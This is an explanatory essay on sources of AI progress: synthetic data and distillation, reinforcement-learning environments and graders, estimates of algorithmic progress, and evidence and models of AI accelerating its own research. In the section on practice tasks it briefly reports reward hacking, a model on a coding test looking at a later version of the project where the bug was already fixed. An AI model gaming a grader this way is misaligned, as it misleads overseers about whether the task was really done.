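About 10 trillion of the 22 trillion tokens in K2-Horizon's training set are synthetic, meaning that AI models wrote them. One way to make such data is to have a model rephrase existing web pages. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens, about 6.5 trillion of them made this way. Another way is to have a model invent problems and write out the reasoning that solves them.

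The main difficulty is variety, because a model that writes trillions of tokens in response to similar requests will repeat itself. The K2 Team's software builds each request from several independently chosen attributes, which gives 66 billion combinations for programming tasks alone. For some of the data, it also includes a real document for the model to work from. To check for repetition, the team compresses the results and compares how much they shrink with how much natural text does, since repetitive text compresses into a smaller file.

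The team doesn't check most of the answers. Each token is a separate example of what comes next, so a long solution with one wrong sum still contains thousands of useful examples. Rejecting every flawed solution would waste these and reduce variety. The software does remove text that breaks off or gets stuck in a loop.

Synthetic data can also transfer ability from one model to another, a process called distillation. In the classic form, a "student" model learns to match the probabilities that a "teacher" model assigns to every possible next token. These probabilities contain more information than the text alone. After "the capital of Australia is", for example, the text contains only "Canberra", but the teacher's probabilities also show that "Sydney" is a more plausible mistake than "banana".

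DistilBERT, a 2019 model trained to imitate Google's language model BERT, kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters. Epoch AI reports that training it took 3% of the compute used for BERT. This reduces compute only for someone who already has BERT, since training both models takes 103% of BERT's compute. More recently, Kim and colleagues distilled eight 300-million-parameter models into one of the same size, which retained 83% of the benefit of using all eight.

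A student model can also learn from its teacher model's writing alone. Some of the training text for A.X K2, another Korean model, came from stronger open models, according to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). Distillation helps developers of such models catch up cheaply, but it can't by itself explain how the strongest teachers got so good.

Training on model output can also make models worse. Suppose a fact appears once in every million sentences, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes a million sentences. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the fact, in which case a new model trained only on those sentences can't learn it. If developers repeat this over several generations, rare knowledge disappears and the text becomes more and more uniform, which researchers call model collapse. To reduce the risk, DeepSeek removes mass-produced and templated pages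 from its web data.

But collapse isn't inevitable. Villalobos and colleagues report that mixing in human text and keeping the data varied both reduce the problem. Model output is also much safer to train on when a program can check it. AlphaZero, for example, learned board games by playing against itself, and the rules determined who had won. A single round of self-training can even help. Kim and colleagues lowered the loss by distilling a model into a new one of the same design.

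Villalobos and colleagues wrote in 2024 that synthetic data had reliably improved models only in fairly narrow fields such as mathematics and code. Developers now use it far more widely. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) says that Upstage used synthetic data to make up for a shortage of good Korean text, and that synthetic data reached 64% of the training mix in the later phases of pretraining. Such models show that training on trillions of synthetic tokens doesn't have to cause collapse, but not how well they would have done with an equal amount of new human text.

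### Practice tasks as data

Reinforcement learning uses tasks instead of ready-made text. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the industry about the environments where models practice. An environment consists of the actions a model can take and the files, websites or programs it acts on. Each task adds an instruction and a grader. In a copy of the Airbnb website, for example, the model might have to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city on certain dates. It clicks and types, and the grader checks its answer. In a programming environment, the model might have to fix a bug, and the grader runs tests on the fix. For tasks without a simple check, another language model can score the work against a list of criteria.

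A good task has to be difficult but possible. Training compares several attempts at the same task, so if they all pass or all fail, the comparison doesn't show which approach is better. Several interviewees wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. They also worried about reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task properly. On one coding test, a model looked at a later version of the project, where programmers had already fixed the bug.

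Tasks usually cost $200 to $2,000 each. A copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a good copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost $300,000. Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in the year after September 2025. The company now spends nearly ten times that amount on computing in a single quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, estimates that training on one task takes about $2,400 of compute. Its *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* predicts that laboratories will pay more for fewer, better tasks. Mechanize would benefit from that, but the arithmetic supports the prediction, since saving $1,000 on a task makes little sense if it wastes $2,400 of compute.

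Models improved first at mathematics and programming because tasks in those subjects are easy to set up as well as easy to grade. A mathematics problem with a known answer usually needs no simulated software, and ordinary programming tools already run tests. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI's o1 improved most in subjects where a computer could verify the answer. Demand is now growing for office tasks, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records. Even in programming, tests have limits, because two programs can both pass while one is much better designed.

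Successful attempts can also become training text for later models, so these environments add to the supply of data. Good tasks and reliable graders are then the scarce resource. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that finding experts wasn't especially hard, but managing them and checking their work was.

### Is "algorithmic progress" mostly data progress?

Forecasters often divide AI progress into growth in compute and "algorithmic progress", which is whatever compute doesn't explain. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that much of this remainder comes from better data. His main example is Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025 that performs far better than Meta's Llama 2 from 2023, although he considers their designs and training setups practically identical. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 was trained on huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style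 questions. Microsoft's small Phi models also did much better than earlier models of the same size and training compute. Millidge also points to Scale AI and Surge AI, two data suppliers with revenues of around $1 billion each.

The examples make it plausible that data plays a large role, but they don't measure how large. Qwen3's training set was bigger as well as better, so the comparison with Llama 2 can't separate the effect of quality from that of quantity. The suppliers' revenues show that laboratories value the data, but not how much it improves their models. Millidge also acknowledges real algorithmic advances, including the methods that made reinforcement learning work, and admits that the case is "theoretically just vibes".

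Writing for Epoch AI, Anson Ho largely agrees that data matters and thinks it explains the past year's gains better than growth in training compute does. But Ho notes that some studies still find very fast efficiency gains after trying to exclude distilled models and synthetic data. Better filtering could explain part of these gains, although the experiments that Villalobos and colleagues reviewed found only modest benefits from data selection, in one case about the same as having 20% more data. The exclusions may also be incomplete, because developers don't always say where their text came from and recent web pages contain a lot of AI writing. Ho's objection therefore weakens the claim that data explains most of the gains, but doesn't refute it.

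Millidge compares the effect of better data to the Flynn effect, the long rise in human IQ scores over the twentieth century. A child who has prepared for an exam for years will beat an equally gifted child who hasn't, and will probably be worse at things the exam doesn't cover. Millidge takes the need for so much specialized training as a sign that models still lack the general ability to learn, and now expects human-level AI somewhat later. One piece of evidence against this view is SemiAnalysis's report that OpenAI's o3 could work out where a photograph was taken without explicit training for that task. If skills carry over like this, developers won't need a separate set of exercises for every job.

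Millidge also proposes testing this directly by training a 2022 design and a 2025 design, each once on 2022 data and once on 2025 data, with the same compute every time. The result would depend on how researchers scored the models. Data full of mathematics and code would probably help a great deal on benchmarks in those subjects but might not help at all in predicting ordinary web pages from 2022.

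## How much comes from better algorithms, and can the credit be divided?

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran an experiment much like the one Millidge proposed. They took a published model recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on combinations of the two, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 one improved results as much as using 3.7 times the compute, and switching datasets improved them as much as using 12 times the compute. The combined gain was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, which is well below the 44-fold gain expected if the two effects multiplied.

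Data therefore contributed more than model design, at least in these small models. Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from almost anything. Estimates of total progress for larger models are also well above 1.57-fold a year, and much of the disagreement arises because researchers define and measure gains differently.

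### When the gain depends on compute

A compute-equivalent gain is a single number only if an improvement helps small and large models equally. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, therefore define it as a function of compute, f(C). If the old method reaches a given performance with compute C, the new method reaches the same performance with C / f(C).

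Suppose f is 5 at 10¹⁸ FLOP and 50 at 10²² FLOP. The new method then needs 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to match an old model that took 10¹⁸, and 2 × 10²⁰ to match one that took 10²². A laboratory that tested the new method only at 10¹⁸ FLOP and assumed f was constant would underestimate f at 10²² FLOP by a factor of ten.

For an improvement that doesn't depend on scale, f is the same at every scale, so one small-scale test is enough. Gains can also shrink with scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes research in which filtering the training data helped at small compute budgets but did harm once there was enough compute.

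### Estimates from past models

The simplest way to estimate algorithmic progress is to track how much compute it takes to reach a fixed score. For example, the compute needed to match AlexNet, the leading image-recognition model of 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019, according to *Algorithmic progress in language models*.

This method makes few assumptions, but the result depends heavily on the target score. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) found that the compute needed for 60% accuracy on an image test halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88% halved about every three weeks. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that early models might need almost unlimited compute to reach a hard target. Choosing a hard target therefore gives algorithms nearly all the credit.

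There are also very few models near any one score. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. A line through those two models implies a fivefold gain every month, or 244 million-fold a year.

The alternative is to fit a statistical model to many systems at once. Anson Ho and colleagues did this in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, using 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They adapted the pretraining formula so that each parameter and each token becomes more useful every year:

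loss = A/(N × e^(gt))^a + B/(D × e^(ht))^b

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens, t is the year, and g and h are the rates at which algorithms make parameters and data more effective. Ho's team found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. This is an efficiency gain of almost threefold a year. Growth in compute contributed more to performance over the period. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of roughly two- to sixfold a year from this study. A later calculation with updated data gave a much wider interval, from 1.5-fold to 64-fold.

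Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, identified a serious problem with this approach. The formula assumes that every laboratory has equally good algorithms in a given year, but some are ahead, and this affects how much data and compute they choose to use. A laboratory with excellent algorithms might use a modest dataset because that is enough to beat its rivals. Its good result is then paired with a small amount of data, so the fit underestimates the effect of data and overestimates the effect of time. If the laboratories with the best algorithms also use the most data, the error goes the other way.

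These errors can be large. Whitfill simulated progress of 45% a year and tried to recover it with the same kind of fit. The estimate was 93% when better algorithms tended to come with smaller datasets (a correlation of −0.5) and 16.5% when they tended to come with larger ones (+0.5).

Whitfill also found a sign that the published rate of progress is too high. The exponent b, which sets how quickly more data reduces loss, is about 0.37 in controlled experiments but about 0.04 in the fit to past models. The estimated rate is inversely proportional to b, so the published rate could be about nine times too high, in which case a halving time of eight months would become six years.

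Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and a ninefold correction may well be too large. The main fit by Ho's team left out the part of the loss that no model can avoid. That omission makes loss look less responsive to data, which would lower the exponent even without selection bias. Ho's team reports that including the unavoidable loss didn't change the halving time.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* partly avoids the selection problem by comparing Llama models of different sizes that Meta trained with the same recipe. Within these families, multiplying compute by e (about 2.7) raised capability by an average of 0.168 on the study's scale. Among the best models from all developers, capability at a fixed amount of compute rose by 0.297 a year, as much as it would have risen from multiplying compute by about six (e^(0.297/0.168)). This estimate is very uncertain, because using one Llama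 family at a time gives anything from 1-fold to 50-fold. It also assumes that better algorithms help equally at every scale.

In a February 2026 review of the evidence for Epoch AI, Ho gave a best guess of about tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. The estimate includes better data and post-training, which most other estimates capture poorly. Ho called the evidence shoddy and said the guess might change from day to day.

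A tenfold gain in efficiency each year is hard to explain by algorithms alone. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate the newer model would be about a million times as efficient, but Ho points out that their designs aren't very different. A direct comparison suggests slower progress of two- to fivefold a year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 and did much better on the MMLU exam.

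### Taking a modern model apart

Whitfill recommended experiments in which researchers decide how much compute each method gets. Gundlach and colleagues began with a 3.6-million-parameter Transformer, the type of network behind most language models since it was introduced in 2017. They replaced one modern component at a time with an older one and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

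The largest gain from any single component, a factor of 1.87, came from changing how and where the network rescales its internal numbers to keep them stable. A better rule for adjusting parameters gave a factor of 1.67, a newer way of encoding word order 1.44, and a newer function inside each layer 1.17. Changing the learning-rate schedule made almost no difference.

Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from replacing an older kind of network with the Transformer, gives a 21.7-fold gain. When Gundlach and colleagues compared the complete old and new designs directly, the gain was only 7.9-fold. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in a Model T because the rest of the car wasn't built for it. Testing parts one at a time can therefore exaggerate what each one contributed.

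The older network was an LSTM, which reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory. Its disadvantage grew with scale. The 7.9-fold gain was for an easy target loss, and the Transformer was 29 times as efficient at a lower loss. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the Transformer's advantage was about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels.

The reason is that the Transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows. In their experiments, reducible loss was proportional to C^(−0.067) for the LSTM and C^(−0.093) for the Transformer. Setting the two losses equal gives

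f(C) ∝ C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) ≈ C^0.28

so each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute nearly doubles the Transformer's advantage. The newer components inside the Transformer barely changed its exponent.

Gundlach and colleagues then extended these curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they use as the compute level for 2023:

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352 |
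| Chinchilla's better balance of model size and data | 3.7 |
| Everything else they included | 2.6 |
| Total | about 3,360 |

The gains from the first two changes depend on scale and together come to about 1,300-fold, or 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. The total is equivalent to about 2.1-fold a year from 2012 to 2023. By their calculation, the fit by Ho's team implies a 22,000-fold gain, which is 6.5 times as large. Better data or many smaller improvements might explain the difference.

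The largest LSTM runs used roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the curves extrapolate to about 100,000 times more compute than the experiments used. Chinchilla, a 2022 model, used 45 times as much compute as even the end of those curves. When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger, while keeping the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of it, so their large share is more reliable than the total. But few researchers have studied how to scale LSTMs, and better settings might have narrowed the gap.

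The share of progress that depends on scale could also be higher. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that sparse models give a constant twofold gain. Forethought cites one study that found a sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP and another that found a twentyfold gain at 10²⁰. The estimates differ, but in both studies the gain grows with compute.

### How an old invention can look like new progress

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, uses these results to argue that steady algorithmic progress is partly an illusion. Suppose the Transformer beats the LSTM by some factor at the scale of 2018 and by ten times that factor at the scale of 2025. If everyone had switched to Transformers in 2018 and only made them bigger for the next seven years, a method that assumes equal gains at every scale would measure a further tenfold algorithmic improvement,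 or 39% a year, even though nobody had improved an algorithm in that time.

Not counting the Transformer itself and the Chinchilla correction, Byrnes estimates that core learning algorithms have improved perhaps tenfold since 2018, or only about a third each year. Byrnes separately counts methods that let models handle longer texts, software tuned to particular chips, better data, and new techniques such as reasoning, whose benefits a measure of training efficiency can't capture.

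Improvements in chip-specific software are easy to count twice. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that algorithmic progress was about fourfold a year, and Byrnes suspects that this includes work that only lets laboratories use their new hardware. Suppose a company's chips run at 60% of peak speed. The company buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and the figure falls to 40%. Engineers then raise it back to 60%. They could call this a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, but anyone who multiplied it by the growth in the company's computing power would count the same improvement twice.

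To check these estimates, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It matches GPT-2 on a set of benchmarks and costs about $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. The cost has thus fallen about 600-fold in seven years, halving every nine months. Byrnes suggests that this could be

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithms) × 2.5 (software optimization) × 8 (better data) = 600

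Only the total cost reduction comes from actual costs, and other ways of dividing it would fit that total equally well. Byrnes says he has never trained a language model. But the example makes it plausible that a cost can fall quickly and steadily while the core algorithms improve slowly. Excluding hardware, the other factors cut the cost 100-fold, or 1.9-fold a year.

### What separates the best models from the rest?

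Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, asked why some models score higher than others. They collected 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025, leaving out reasoning models, and fitted this equation to their scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam:

log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(training compute) + period + developer + remainder

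The log-odds of a score s is the natural logarithm of s/(1 − s). The period term represents progress that all developers share, and the developer term represents each company's own methods, or "secret sauce". The remainder is whatever else makes a particular model better or worse than expected.

The study divided up the variation in scores using the Shapley method, a way of splitting a team's winnings among its members in game theory. The method adds the factors to the regression one at a time, in every possible order, and records how much each one improves the fit. A factor's share is its average improvement across all the orders. Across all 809 models, compute explained 32% of the variation, developers explained 14%, and shared progress explained less than 10%. These three factors left nearly half of the variation unexplained.

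Mertens and colleagues report that compute explains 80 to 90% of performance differences at the frontier, a headline result that comes from a different calculation. They took the top-scoring model from each of two periods, added up the terms of its equation, and calculated each term's share of the total. Compute's share was 77% for Llama 2 70B in the first period and 88% for GPT-4.5 in the last.

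The results are very different for small models. Mertens and colleagues also looked for the smallest model from a major developer that scored at least 15% after correcting for guessing. The table breaks down the change in log-odds for both comparisons.

| Source of the change | Best model: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Smallest model above 15%: Flan UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
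| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer's methods | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total (separately rounded) | +2.5 | +0.1 |

Among the top models, scores rose from 30% to 85% while training compute grew about 5,000-fold. At the 15% level, Minitron 4B scored slightly higher than Flan UL2 with a fiftieth of the compute. When Mertens and colleagues included small developers, the compute needed fell by a factor of almost 8,000. Distillation can inflate such figures, because the training compute reported for a small model usually excludes the compute used to train its teacher.

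The frontier result depends on a doubtful estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute. OpenAI hasn't published the figure, and the outside estimate in the data is about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, eight times Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4. If the true figure were a tenth of that, compute's contribution would fall from 2.9 to about 2.1, and GPT-4.5 would look much less inefficient for its size. Compute would still be the largest contributor, and Mertens and colleagues found that it was also the main driver when they left out every model whose compute estimate came from the same source. But the data end just as reasoning models were taking over, so the result may not apply to progress since then.

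### Why the shares disagree

These results are compatible with fast algorithmic progress. In the same regression, shared progress between early 2023 and late 2024 was equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute. That is a three- to fourfold gain per year, slightly faster than the 2024 estimate by Ho's team. Shared progress explains little of the variation between models because all models from the same period benefit from it, but training compute differed 1,300-fold between models near the top and bottom of the range. If every laboratory had used the same amount of compute, compute would have explained none of the differences between their models, however much it had contributed to progress over time.

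How much credit goes to better methods also depends on the comparison. Tracking the compute needed to reach a fixed score attributes any fall to better methods and can't credit added compute. Comparing the best models of each period can credit both, because developers pursuing the highest score use better methods and far more compute.

Even with perfect data, there may be no single correct way to divide the credit, because the split can depend on the order in which the gains are counted. In the earlier example of effective compute, a laboratory's training compute grew fivefold in a year and its algorithms became three times as efficient. In units of 10²⁴ FLOP, effective compute rose from 1 to 15, a gain of 14. If compute is counted first, it adds 4 and algorithms add the other 10, so compute gets 29% of the credit. If algorithms are counted first, they add 2 and compute adds 12, so compute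 gets 86%.

Logarithms solve this problem when the inputs simply multiply. Compute's share is then log 5 / log 15, or 59%, in either order. But they don't solve it when improvements depend on scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme example, in which capability is

min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms, T is training compute, and min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. Better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to take advantage of them. Suppose both start at 10 and grow to 100:

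| | Compute = 10 | Compute = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms = 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Algorithms = 100 | 100 | 10,000 |

Capability grows 100-fold in total. If compute grows first, it multiplies capability by 10 and better algorithms then multiply it by another 10, so each gets half the credit on a logarithmic scale. If algorithms improve first, they add nothing, and compute gets all the credit. The usual method divides capability by compute and takes the result as a measure of algorithmic progress. Here that ratio rises from 10 to 100, a tenfold improvement that would have added nothing to capability without more compute.

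The Shapley method would average the two orders and give compute 75% of the credit. That rule is consistent, but it doesn't predict what would happen if either input stopped growing. Better algorithms would add nothing if compute stayed at 10, while more compute would still raise capability tenfold if algorithms stayed at 10.

The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline method. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of modern sparse Transformers that use more and more compute but keep the same design. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows 63% a year, but by the twofold estimate, their advantage over ordinary Transformers doesn't grow at all. A forecast that extends the trend relative to LSTMs could therefore be accurate for years while laboratories get no improvement over the methods they already use.

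Forecasters therefore need to ask a more specific question, such as how much better models would get if laboratories kept improving their algorithms but stopped increasing their training compute. Past trends can't answer this, because compute and algorithms grew together. The answer matters most for forecasts of AI that improves itself. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models AI research with fixed compute and finds that knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether progress keeps accelerating, while knowing all the other inputs would remove 24%.

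## Is AI now speeding up its own development?

AI companies now use their own models to do much of the work of building the next ones. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI wrote a few percent of the code Anthropic approved in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. Between March and August 2026, the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% to 26%.

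This work forms a feedback loop. AI helps with research, and the research produces better algorithms, which make AI more capable and so more useful for research. A loop like this can still fade out, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last.

### When does the loop accelerate?

Economists often describe research with an equation of this form:

growth rate of A = c × R^λ / A^β

A is the efficiency of the algorithms, R is the amount of research effort and c is a constant. If λ is less than 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the pace of discovery, partly because they duplicate each other's work. If β is above 0, progress gets harder as the easy ideas run out. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) calls these effects "stepping on toes" and "fishing out".

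Suppose AI does all the research and the amount of hardware stays fixed. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the company can run twice as many AI researchers, so R grows in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ − β). It rises over time if the ratio r = λ/β is above 1, stays constant if r is exactly 1, and falls if r is below 1. This ratio is called the returns to research effort.

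For example, if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, r is 1.5. Each doubling of efficiency then makes growth 15% faster. If the first doubling takes 6 months, the second takes 5.2 and the third 4.5. If β is 0.8 instead, r is 0.75, and the same three doublings take 6, 6.9 and 7.9 months.

One way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort over a period of steady progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* assumes that efficiency and research effort both tripled each year, which makes r exactly 1. But estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. The same paper cites an estimate by Gundlach and colleagues of a 2.5-fold yearly gain for pretraining the largest models. If effort still tripled each year, that estimate would make r about 0.8, and Ho's best guess of a tenfold gain would make it 2.1.

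According to Chan and colleagues, Ho and Whitfill found central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI. If r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half. An earlier study by Erdil and others also found median values above 1 in several fields, including computer vision and reinforcement learning. However, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that those values weren't statistically significantly different from 1. These estimates suggest acceleration but don't establish it.

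AI doesn't do all the research yet, so for now the strength of the loop also depends on how much research effort a better model adds. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates this in three steps:

- Raising a model's ECI score by one point takes about 15% more effective compute.
- If training compute is fixed, the whole 15% has to come from better algorithms. With r at 1, that takes 15% more research effort.
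- So the loop sustains its own acceleration only if each extra ECI point adds more than 15% to research effort.

Anthropic's engineers reported in early 2026 that AI made them four times as productive. Models had gained about 16 ECI points since the company launched its coding agent in February 2025, so productivity rose by about 9% per point, compounded. That is below the threshold, and the true gain is probably smaller because the fourfold figure is probably too high. But the benefit per point seems to be growing, so an average over the whole period may understate how strong the feedback loop is now.

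### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The most direct evidence that progress has sped up is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's team, equal to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), although Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

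METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. In the main published measurement, scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures might have been too low, or that Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that a single jump when Mythos Preview arrived, with progress otherwise continuing at the old rate, could explain the results for the public models alone. The unreleased models in the data don't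 fit that explanation.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speedup, although other factors had probably contributed to the faster progress in late 2025. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI provides 80% of the extra 0.9, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. AI would then be multiplying the pace by about 1.6. The same calculation with the 1.4 figure gives a multiplier of only about 1.3.

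Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers. The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgment more for the cause of the speedup than for its size.

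Anthropic's internal figures were similar. In a public document in August, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from an indicator in the private version of that document. Both estimates rely on Anthropic's data, so METR's doesn't independently confirm the company's.

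METR also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. But it saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

### How much faster must the researchers be?

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues in three steps that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

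The first step separates algorithms from training compute. Effective compute is the product of the two, so their growth rates add up when measured on a logarithmic scale. Let a be the old growth rate of algorithmic efficiency and t the growth rate of training compute. If the total doubles while t stays the same, the new rate for algorithms has to be

2(a + t) − t = 2a + t

Dividing by a gives a speedup of 2 + t/a. Cotra puts it at about 2.5 to 3, which implies that t is between 0.5a and a. The speedup is higher if compute contributed more. In the earlier example, effective compute grows 15-fold in a year, fivefold from training compute and threefold from algorithms. Two years of progress in one year would mean 225-fold growth. Training compute would still provide a factor of 5, so algorithms would have to provide a factor of 45. Algorithmic progress would then be about 3.5 times as fast as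 before.

This step assumes that benchmark scores rise with the logarithm of effective compute and that algorithmic gains multiply with training compute in the same way at every scale. Cotra then uses a wider range of 2 to 3, because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

The second step separates researchers' labor from the compute they use for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two are equally important and combine like this:

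pace of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labor × experiment compute)

If experiment compute grows no faster than before, labor has to increase by the square of the speedup, so a speedup of 2 to 3 takes 4 to 9 times the labor. This range depends heavily on the assumption that labor and compute are equally important. If labor had an exponent of one-third instead of one-half, the range would be 8 to 27 times, and with two-thirds it would be about 3 to 5 times.

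The third step allows for ideas getting harder to find. Suppose algorithms normally become three times as efficient in a year but have improved at twice that rate for six months. They are then 1.7 times as efficient as they would otherwise have been, and the easiest ideas have been used up sooner. If λ and β are both 1, keeping up the faster pace takes 1.7 times as much total research effort. Because of the square root, this requires three times as much labor, which raises the requirement from 4 times to 12 times. Cotra's own rough estimate is 10 times.

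A tenfold increase here means each researcher does ten days of work in a day, which is more useful than having ten people each do one day's work. Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a similar figure of about 12 times. This is weak support, since people can easily overestimate how much AI helps them.

Another estimate is based on the amount of code produced. Anthropic's engineers were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI, and Kwa (2026), in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, argues that this implies a more than twofold speedup from coding agents alone. For example, if code and other work were equally important in a formula like Cotra's, eight times the code would give √8, or about 2.8, times the output. One reader objected that faster coding lets a team test more ideas without finding good ones any more often.

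Cotra claims that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. After METR's findings, Davidson (2026, *Updates from METR report*) expects AI to automate its own research much sooner than before, but is only moderately more confident that progress would keep accelerating afterward. A one-time doubling of the pace is compatible with r below 1, and experiments could still become a bottleneck.

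### Experiments need compute

Researchers have to test their ideas, and tests on large models take a lot of compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, model this with a standard formula from economics:

research effort = (w × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − w) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

K is experiment compute, L is labor, and w is the weight on compute. σ measures how easily labor can replace compute. More labor can make up for fewer experiments if σ is above 1, but if σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling no matter how many AI researchers a company runs. This table shows how much research effort increases when compute is fixed and the two inputs have equal weights.

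| σ | 10 times the labor | 100 times the labor | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 1.98 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | No ceiling |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 30 times | No ceiling |

Cotra's square-root formula is the case where σ is 1. Doubling labor then raises research effort by only 41%, so with fixed compute, r has to be above 2, not just above 1, for progress to keep accelerating. If σ is below 1, an explosion is possible only if ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

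To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. This gave a σ of 2.58, which means that labor and compute are good substitutes. But experiments may have to get larger as the best models do. When they counted experiments near the size of the largest models instead of raw compute, σ was about zero, which means that extra labor is useless without extra experiments.

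So the same 27 yearly observations support opposite conclusions, and the data are poor. Nobody outside the companies knew how much compute went to research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always one-third of training compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* later estimated that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs and the rest to experiments.

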